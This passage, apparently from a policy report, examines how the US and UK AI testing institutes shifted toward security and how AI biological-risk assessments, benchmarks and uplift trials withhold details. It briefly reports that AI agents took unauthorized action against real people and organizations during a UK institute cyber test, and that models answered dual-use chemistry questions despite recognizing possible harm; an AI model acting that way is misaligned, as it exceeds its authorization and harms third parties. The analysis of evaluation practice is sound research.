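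That monitoring is the first of the accord's "four layers". The companies also promised an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

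For biological risk, the accord gives the first responsibility to the companies, but most of their staff can't read intelligence about attackers. An outside auditor without a clearance and a need-to-know can check whether a company follows its own biosecurity rules, but not whether those rules address the threats that worry the government. The classified and private systems could each work as intended and still miss a danger that someone comparing them would notice.

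The White House could connect the two through its AI task force, which is chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported in early October that the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline in early 2027. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and gave them until December 31 to hire auditors. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the companies will publish a roadmap of technical controls for biosecurity and cybersecurity by the end of the year. If they do, outsiders will be able to read about the subject even though Memorandum 25's roadmap did not have to be made public.

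Some government testing work is still public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI models in chemistry, which it made in partnership with the testing center. Officials evidently don't think every weapons-related test has to be secret. Outside scientists can criticize a published benchmark, but developers can also train their models on it, so its scores may become less informative over time.

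Two other 2026 policies are mainly about biology and apply to AI only in limited ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a July policy on high-risk research that covers plans to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the software, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. The second policy, released on November 5, requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence.

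The DNA policy puts duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. One advantage over secret model testing is that a supplier can stop a suspicious order without knowing which model designed the sequence or what any classified evaluation found. But the purchasing rule applies to people who receive federal money, so an attacker without a grant could look for a supplier that doesn't check orders.

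## The turn of AI safety institutes toward security since 2025

In 2023 the British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Officials presented the changes as a sharper focus on threats such as biological weapons, while critics suspected that the institutes were giving up other public concerns. Some observers thought only the names had changed. Names are easy to change, so each institute's research, hiring and publications are better evidence of its priorities.

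### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl) and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

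Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. However, Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the renaming as a significant change of approach.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, while the institute would keep studying a classic safety subject, the risk that AI systems might do harm without anyone misusing them. He said the collaboration with Dstl on models' dual-use scientific abilities was already under way.

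Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, saw the institute's partnership with Dstl as a turn toward using AI in defense (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). She feared that flawed systems would be approved after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day it renamed the institute, though a unit other than the institute had negotiated it.

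The posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* allow a rough test of these views. The institute published 23 posts in the year before the renaming. Judging by their titles and summaries, none was mainly about bias or freedom of speech, so Kyle was dropping work that had hardly been visible. In the 20 months after it, the institute published 72 posts, raising the rate from about two a month to three and a half.

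Hacking became much more prominent in the institute's posts. At least seven later posts report mainly on how well models can carry out cyberattacks, while no earlier post reported hacking tests alone. But the institute also wrote about whether chatbots mislead voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter users and how much they speed up office work. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its own cyber tests, which it probably would have kept quiet if it had become secretive. The counts include only what the institute chose to post, from research papers to partnership notices, so they measure its public activity and not its whole program.

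### How the British biology team works

The chemical and biological team is closer to secret government work than those posts suggest. *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement the AI Security Institute published under its new name, described a team of around 20 people, including machine learning engineers, biologists, chemists and government specialists. They study general chatbots and specialized biological models, such as those that design proteins.

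In 2026 the AI Security Institute's chem-bio team sought a virologist to help design tests and judge whether a model's answers were scientifically meaningful or "merely plausible-sounding". The advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, says the team planned to work more closely with the security services than ever before. A second advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, sought someone to arrange joint research and data sharing with Dstl, the defence ministry and the public health agency, and to work out what access to classified computers the team needed.

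Applicants for both jobs had to be comfortable with the constraints of classified work and able to make sound trade-offs between openness and security. The team therefore selects for tolerance of secrecy before new staff see any secret material.

The AI Security Institute's virologist needs two levels of security clearance. Security Check clearance normally requires five years of residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, which is more thorough, normally requires around ten. These rules are unusually strict for the institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for its technical jobs and sponsor their visas.

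Before it was renamed, the AI Safety Institute advertised a post leading research on specialized biological and chemical models that required Developed Vetting and was limited to British nationals. After the renaming, an advertisement for a co-leader covering much the same research required only Security Check clearance and was open to several other nationalities. Clearance requirements seem to have depended more on the particular job than on the institute's name.

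A cleared virologist can use secret reports about attackers to design tests, but the public sees less of the result. The AI Security Institute tells prospective collaborators that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. Only two of the 72 later posts carry the "Chem-Bio" tag, both from October 26, 2026. They concern safeguards for biological models and whether coding agents can rebuild such models from published descriptions. The tag misses some work because general reports can also cover biology, as one did in May 2024. Still, two tagged posts in 20 months is not much for a team of around 20.

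### Three American names

The American AI safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the renamed center as "pro-innovation, pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also look for foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems.

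Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but the duties he gave the center were mostly about national security.

Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the government was putting speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposite view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement published by MacKenzie, and welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name."

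By September 30, 2026, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's preferred term for AI. The change had little to do with security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, the phrase the Commerce Department had used in June 2025. A House Science Committee bill text dated June 22, 2026 would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

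NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on September 30, lists six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks, tests models that predict or design biological molecules, and assesses what the results mean for national security. The frontier assessment team writes reports and memos for government readers. The applied systems team studies how AI performs in real use, and its readers include the intelligence agencies.

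Every employee must be a US citizen. This makes it easier to get staff security clearances later but shuts out foreign researchers. The rule is broader than Britain's because it covers all six teams, not just the posts that handle secrets. It had little immediate effect on recruitment because none of the teams was hiring.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The White House became more involved in the center in the spring of 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who leads the Office of Science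 and Technology Policy. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

On June 9, a week after Trump signed Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Cairncross was one of those officials. The Journal, which did not name its sources, linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

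The administration was divided, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI program, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). His office released the letter four days later. Budd supported the security agencies' role and praised the NSA's expertise. But he thought that published findings helped American companies and outside researchers, and that the center had warned businesses away from unsafe products through its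 reports on Chinese models. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers.

Budd argued for openness mostly on grounds of competition. He did not mention biology, where openness would be harder to defend because a detailed report on what a model can do with pathogens might help an attacker as well as a competitor. His letter is weak evidence that officials gave the instruction, since the only source he cited was the newspaper story. He wrote that officials had told the center to "cease" publishing, whereas the newspaper had described a pause.

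### What the center published afterward

The center published another model assessment three weeks after Budd's letter. The table lists the model assessments that appear in updates from NIST and the British institute.

| Date | Model | Developer | Joint with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic, US | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | No |
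| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | No |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | No |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Yes |
| After August 14, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | No |

The center published three public assessments of Chinese models in the first six months after the reported instruction, as many as in the year before it. It also published guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's success at a task. The Associated Press was therefore wrong to report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

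The story would have been right about American models, because the last assessment devoted to one appeared in December 2024, before Trump took office and before either renaming. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, as the Miami Herald also reported, but had published only five of the assessments in the table. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one report can cover several evaluations. Even so, the center was keeping most of its work private well before the instruction in June.

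Fear of misuse does not explain this pattern well, because it would be a stronger reason to withhold the reports on Chinese models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. An attacker could use that information more easily than a report on an American model that its developer can monitor and withdraw.

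Competition with China fits the record better. Publishing the faults of Chinese models discourages customers from using those models, while American companies give the center access voluntarily and might stop if it published embarrassing results. The reports do include American models for comparison. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards.

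Outsiders can't tell whether the instruction was meant to cover Chinese models, or whether officials relaxed it after Budd's letter. They also can't tell whether it kept any report on an American model from being published.

Working with security agencies does not by itself require this silence. The British institute has closer publicly known ties to defense and intelligence bodies, yet in 2026 it published test results on the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had reportedly worried the White House. What each government wanted the public to see seems to explain the difference better.

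### The planned move to the White House

On October 12, 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report did not name the three officials.

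The change seems to have been looser than that plan. Two former government officials told the Associated Press in early November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has publicly confirmed that three people changed jobs. NIST's careers page still lists the center as reporting to the NIST director, but the page was last updated before the plan became public.

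Some critics worried that the White House would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts carry out such policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. An office with the president's attention may get both more staff and less freedom to publish. The arrangement might also get worrying results from biological testing to someone who can act on them sooner, if the people at the White House understand the biology.

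### Whether a security identity brought support

A security label might be a practical choice because it could give testers access to secret knowledge about attackers and protect them from politicians who regard "safety" as a cover for regulation. The British evidence on access is mixed. The biology team already had posts requiring Developed Vetting under the old name, so it could employ people cleared to read secrets without the word "security". The team planned much deeper work with the security services in 2026, but in its advertisements it attributed the urgency to the speed of AI progress in biology, not to the new name.

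In the United States, the companies' renegotiated agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The Commerce Department's AI center has struggled to win political support. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

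The best evidence for the practical view is that the center still exists. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recalls that many changes followed Trump's return, and that observers expected the center to shift from safety to speeding up AI development. The center kept testing models instead, even though Trump had revoked the order under which the Biden administration set it up. The new administration probably found duties headed by cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to accept than a general concern with safety, but there is no way to know whether the center would have survived under its old name.

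### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have not clearly followed. Australia kept the word "safety" in the name of its AI Safety Institute, which signed an agreement with the British institute in May 2026 to share research and testing methods. A joint statement by Britain and Germany the following month used both "safety" and "security".

The international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and by February 2026 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members chose a name that refers to method rather than security, so countries that disagree about the purpose of testing can all accept it. In July they met in Seoul to work on common standards for evaluating models.

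## Published AI biological risk assessments and what they withhold

AI companies and government institutes publish assessments of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, normally in shortened form. A government tester may cut material to protect secrets, while a company may cut it for safety or commercial reasons. Readers need to know what a full assessment contains to judge how much is missing.

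### The parts of an assessment

An assessment starts from a threat scenario, which is an assumption about who the attacker is and what they are trying to do. The evaluators turn the scenario into questions for the model or laboratory tasks for people. If people take part, some use the model and a comparison group works without it. The evaluators then score the answers or the laboratory work, calculate a result and draw a conclusion about risk. Practice varies a good deal, so the table is only a rough guide to what evaluators publish.

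| Part | Usually public | Often withheld | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Kind of attacker, such as a novice or a trained biologist | Organism, method, and any intelligence behind the choice | Safety, sources |
| Questions or tasks | Number, subject and format | Most of the wording and the correct answers | Safety, test integrity |
| Participants | Number and level of training | Names | Privacy |
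| Comparison group | Whether there was one, and what it could use | Its detailed results | Seldom explained |
| Scoring | Scale and type of grader | Marking guide | Safety, test integrity |
| Result | An average, or a comparison with other models | Results for each step | Safety |
| Conclusion | Whether the model crosses a risk threshold | How close it came | Seldom explained |

Readers need to know which scenario a risk conclusion covers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, because the model was doing better on the company's evaluations. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Both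 statements can be true, because the protections were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but someone who read only one would misjudge the model.

Companies tend to describe their safeguards more fully than their tests. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic gives about two pages to the threat model for producing known chemical and biological weapons, and about two more to what its models can do. The section on safeguards is longer, with headings for automated filters, monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. Two pages is enough space for a judgment about capabilities and some supporting evidence, but not for the detail an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

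### Tests built around attackers

Many biological benchmarks are long lists of questions that evaluators use to compare models on a common scale. One of the best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. In December 2025, a team from the research firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group published a different design in three papers. The first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), identifies three faults in the older approach.

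A benchmark made of unconnected questions doesn't show whether a model can help with a whole task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, ten on each of ten tasks. One model answers three questions correctly on every task, and another answers all ten correctly on three tasks and none on the rest. Both score 30 percent, but only the second could take someone through a task from beginning to end.

Older tests also don't distinguish enough between types of attackers. A government laboratory might ask about advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask basic questions. Ackerman and colleagues think low-skilled groups like the cell matter more than most benchmarks imply, because they are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from help. But these groups' questions may look just like those of an innocent beginner.

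The third fault is that a purely scientific test covers only part of an attack. Attackers also have to choose a target and avoid attention, and the test misses any help a model gives with these tasks. Access to a model could also make people more willing to try, if it makes them more confident of success.

The team built a hierarchy with five levels. Broad categories of activity, such as production, contain elements, which contain tasks. Each task has queries that an attacker might need to answer, and each query leads to one or more prompts for the model. Evaluators can add up the results for a task or a category to see where a model would help an attacker most. The first version covers only bacteria.

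*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 1,010 prompts on one open-source model. Combining test runs and removing duplicates, refusals and nonsense left 942 answers. The nonsense included advice about Brussels sprouts, which the model had confused with the bacterium *Brucella*. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity or covert operations rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each one. Each expert rated between 200 and 400 answers, so each answer got about three to six ratings on average. That is reasonable, because reviewers of intelligence reports needed at least three raters to reach dependable scores.

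The papers describe their methods with unusual openness but disclose less of their evidence. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because it seldom refused dangerous requests and publicizing its performance might lead attackers to it, so nobody else can repeat the pilot on the same model. In the first paper, the team also cited its own earlier experiments as showing that models can give a lot of operational help, but explained in a footnote that nondisclosure and security concerns prevented it from describing them. Readers can't tell which details a client wanted kept private and which would be dangerous to publish.

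The design also has limits that more openness would not remove. As Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody known to have worked on these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the scenarios come from past cases and reasoning. The pilot also can't show how many people would have succeeded with the written answers, because it measured experts' opinions of them and nobody tried to use them.

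### DualChem and its held-out questions

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale and the US testing center released in October 2026, shows how much evaluators can publish while withholding the questions. FedScoop reports that experts selected its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and that reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67 percent.

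The questions are realistic and have both harmless and harmful uses, unlike the openly malicious requests in many earlier tests. Scale compared the models' assessments of each question's danger with experts' assessments and found large differences. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

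Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it was essential that models had never seen the questions, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. If a model can answer half of the 600 questions and its developer accidentally trains it on 100 of the 600, it could score 58 percent without knowing any more chemistry. That 8-point gain would be about half the gap between a typical model and the best.

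Holding back the questions also means outsiders must trust Scale's account of what they measure. NIST calls this the problem of construct validity, and gives the example of claiming that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the test only measured its accuracy on math problems. Similarly, DualChem's accuracy scores don't measure uplift unless someone also finds out how well beginners answer the same questions with a textbook or a search engine, and whether correct answers help them in a laboratory.

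### What "no significant uplift" can conceal

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring uplift, but their results are easy to summarize badly. Suppose evaluators give 80 novices a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. They randomly assign 40 to use an AI model and 40 to use only ordinary internet searches. Sixteen of the 40 with the model succeed (40 percent), compared with 10 of the 40 without it (25 percent).

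The gain is 15 percentage points. To see how much of it could be luck, the evaluators calculate its standard error, which is the square root of (0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) + (0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40), or about 10.3 points. They multiply this by 1.96 to get a margin of about 20 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about −5 to 35 points. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluators can truthfully report "no significant uplift."

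The data fit a gain of 30 points about as well as they fit no gain, but a reader who sees only that phrase would probably assume that the model made little difference. From the same 26 successes, the evaluators could also truthfully report that 60 percent more people succeeded with the model than without it, which would sound alarming.

Now suppose a larger trial has 400 people in each group, and 100 in each succeed. The estimated gain is zero, with an interval from about 6 points below zero to 6 above. This is much better evidence that the model adds little, but the summary would again be "no significant uplift." Whether evaluators use that phrase depends mostly on how many people took part. If the first trial had been twice as large with the same percentages, its interval would have run from about 1 to 29 points, and the evaluators would have reported significant uplift.

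A trial with 40 people in each group has only about a 30 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model raises success from 25 to 40 percent. For an 80 percent chance, the evaluators would need about 150 people in each group, which is expensive because everyone needs a laboratory bench and supervision.

The difficulty of the task matters too. If 38 of 40 novices succeed without the model, the model can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. If nobody succeeds in either group, the task may be too hard for success rates to reveal real help with the early steps. So readers need the comparison group's success rate even if they can't know what the task was.

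None of these numbers would help an attacker, but the top of the interval is often the most useful one for an official deciding whether to restrict a model. The large trial rules out a gain of 20 points, which an official might consider unacceptable, but the small trial doesn't.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows that evaluators can publish such details when the subject is harmless. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly assigned people to use one of two Claude models while they spent eight hours making a piece of software run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR published this speed-up of 1.8 times with a 95 percent interval. The study was a pilot, and METR warns that its research notes get less review than its full reports. The study also compared Fable 5 with an older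 model, Opus 4.6, rather than with unaided work, so the figure does not measure the total help from AI.

The US testing center may make this kind of reporting more common. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the center's draft guide to uplift studies, released on November 24, 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027, so its advice on what evaluators should disclose could still change. An earlier draft on automated tests, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was meant to support "validity, transparency, and reproducibility", and the center hoped evaluators would adopt its practices voluntarily. For uplift studies, the final guide would do the most good if it got evaluators to report four things they can disclose without naming an organism: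 the size of each group, the number of successes in each, what the comparison group could use, and the uncertainty interval.

In 2025 the research organization Active Site tested whether AI models helped novices with virology work in a laboratory, and found no uplift. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given bad advice. Newer models gave better advice on the same problems. If missing skill had been the only obstacle, the original result might have stayed true for years, but developers can fix bad advice. A summary that reported only the lack of uplift would have left out the bad advice, which readers need to know about to judge how long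 the result will hold.

### What the institutes and a company have reported

Recent biological findings from the two government institutes and from Anthropic are hard to compare because they measure different things. The US testing center found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. This difference in refusals doesn't show how useful the answers were, or whether a novice could have acted on them.

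The British institute's two biology posts of October 2026 are mainly about specialized tools, and neither is about how much a chatbot helps a beginner. One covers rebuilding models from published descriptions, which matters for secrecy because keeping a model private protects little if a coding agent can rebuild it from the paper.

Anthropic's published position on its newer models is closer to an overall judgment. Ortutay quotes the company as saying that "the evidence is no longer certain" for current models, which can assist with complex research, so it can't give the assurance it gave about older ones. It therefore restricts a wide range of biological questions in models such as Claude Fable 5. This is more candid than a bare claim of safety, but "no longer certain" could mean a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance of serious uplift. The company isn't bound by the intelligence agencies' rules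 on probability words.

The public has a comparison of refusals, some research on specialized tools, and a company's statement of doubt. Readers can't use these to rank models by biological risk, partly because of differences in secrecy and partly because the evaluators didn't all run the same test.

The American and British institutes at least name the models they assess. The US center named GLM-5.2 despite its weaker safeguards, whereas Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of another downloadable model because it rarely refused requests. Naming such a model warns businesses and researchers but also saves an attacker some searching. Withholding the name probably doesn't delay an attacker for long, because they can try several models and see which ones answer. Delaying the name's release is easier to justify when a company runs the model on its own computers and can fix it before the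 report comes out.

### A company threat report as an intelligence product

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real attempts to misuse its models, including by people doing biological research. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and cover seven areas, from hacking and fraud to conventional weapons and biology. Investigators reviewed what users had done and inferred who they probably were and what they wanted. The report includes no trial or benchmark, and it discloses only part of what the investigators found.

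In the biological case that drew most attention, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help writing a grant proposal to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, according to Ortutay. The proposed changes concerned how well the virus spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic accepted that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous. The company was suspicious partly because of who made the request, and *Anthropic says its models were misused for biological weapons research* (Combs, 2026) quotes it as citing an "institutional affiliation that was a cause of concern".

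Jefferson and Clear Vision raised the same problem of judging intent, but here the judge is a private company. Its judgment rests partly on the applicant's identity, and the public doesn't know the name of the institution. Grant applications are also an ordinary part of open science, and someone planning a secret weapon might avoid reviewers. But a government could fund part of a weapons program through normal-looking grants, much as the Soviet Union hid its program inside a pharmaceutical enterprise. Anthropic may have information that settles the matter, but readers can't tell whether it does.

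The report resembles an intelligence product in other ways. Anthropic gives groups code names, such as GTG-20006 for a hacking operation, and calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for Russian state hackers. Its forecasts begin with "we assess". Anthropic shares some of what it knows with authorities and other companies, so different readers get different versions. It has good reasons to keep its detection methods private, since future users could learn to evade them.

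Anthropic also uses "uplift" in a way that would be hard to test. Its section on hacking defines the term as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. But investigators see only what happened with AI and have to imagine what would have happened without it, whereas researchers running a trial can observe a second group that doesn't use AI. Ackerman and colleagues use the word to mean a model's advantage over other sources of information, such as search engines. A reader who sees the word in several reports could easily think they all measured the same thing.

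Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases and says they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how many scientists misuse its models. The company says it found no misuse of its most advanced models apart from one case of copying. This could mean the models' safeguards worked or some misuse went unnoticed. The company also had a commercial interest in looking vigilant, because it was preparing to go public that autumn.

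Anthropic's account differs from a government estimate, mostly in the company's favor. Anthropic published on its own initiative and within weeks of the latest events. For the Russian operation, it listed technical traces that other organizations could search for on their own computers to check whether the company was right. A suspicious grant proposal leaves no such traces for outsiders to find. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that companies were in an uncomfortable position if they had to make value judgments for the whole society without democratic oversight. In a biological case, the company may turn down a scientist whose work would have been useful, and that scientist may have no way to see the evidence or appeal.

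### Safety, test integrity and sources

Evaluators have three main reasons for withholding parts of an assessment, and each applies to different parts. One is safety, which justifies withholding facts that would help an attacker, such as the correct answers or the step at which novices most often fail. These facts stay dangerous for as long as the method works, no matter who publishes them.

Evaluators withhold questions and marking guides to protect the integrity of a test, because a model could learn from them. This reason applies to harmless questions as much as to dangerous ones, but only until the evaluators retire the test. They could then publish the harmless questions so that outsiders could check whether the test measured what the evaluators said it did.

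Biodefense agencies keep their reasons for choosing a scenario secret to protect sources, such as an informant who reported that a group keeps failing at one step. An AI company has a similar reason to hide how it noticed a suspicious user, and it also owes its ordinary customers privacy.

In the hypothetical trial with 80 novices, evaluators could withhold the organism and the hardest step for safety, the marking guide to keep the test valid, and the scenario's origin to protect a source. None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of participants, the ten and sixteen successes, or the interval. An evaluator who leaves those out must have another motive, such as a contractual obligation, a wish to keep a company's cooperation, or embarrassment about a small study.

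The one serious objection to publishing results is that a bad enough result can itself be dangerous. A report that a named model doubled novices' success would show people who wanted to do harm which model to use. But if evaluators withheld only such results, people would soon learn that a missing result meant a dangerous model. It would be better to delay every detailed result for the same period, long enough for the developer to fix the model.

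### Remedies that evaluators have tried

Publishing a test's methods while keeping its questions private has the best record of actual use. DualChem works this way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models in selected areas on data it keeps private, and NIST has described a "sequestered testbed" for researchers. These arrangements protect a test well and let outsiders criticize its design, but outsiders can't check for badly worded questions or wrong answers in the marking guide, which the evaluator's own reviewers may miss.

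Cleared outside reviewers can find such mistakes. In 2008, the National Research Council's committee found mathematical errors in Homeland Security's secret risk ranking. The government institutes already do part of this job for AI companies, since they employ biologists with clearances and can test unreleased models. It is much less clear who checks the institutes. Reviewers also need enough time and complete material, as Michael Osterholm's complaint about the bird flu briefing showed.

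Tiered access lets vetted researchers see more than the public does. Officials gave up on it for the bird flu papers because they thought it too hard to arrange. The second look at the Active Site trial is more encouraging. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organization RAND worked from the participants' conversations and found a cause they could not have identified from the success rates alone. They needed no intelligence files, and it is easier to arrange access to a study's records than to the secret reports behind a scenario.

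Unclassified summaries are the easiest remedy to provide and the easiest to abuse. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq omitted caveats from the original, and a summary of an AI trial could omit the uncertainty interval just as easily. The public may also have to sue to get a summary. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a post by a frequent critic of the AI industry, describes how Protect Democracy requested and then sued for records on the government's secret framework for evaluating advanced models. The government responded with 132 pages, which Marcus says reveal the framework only "very partly".
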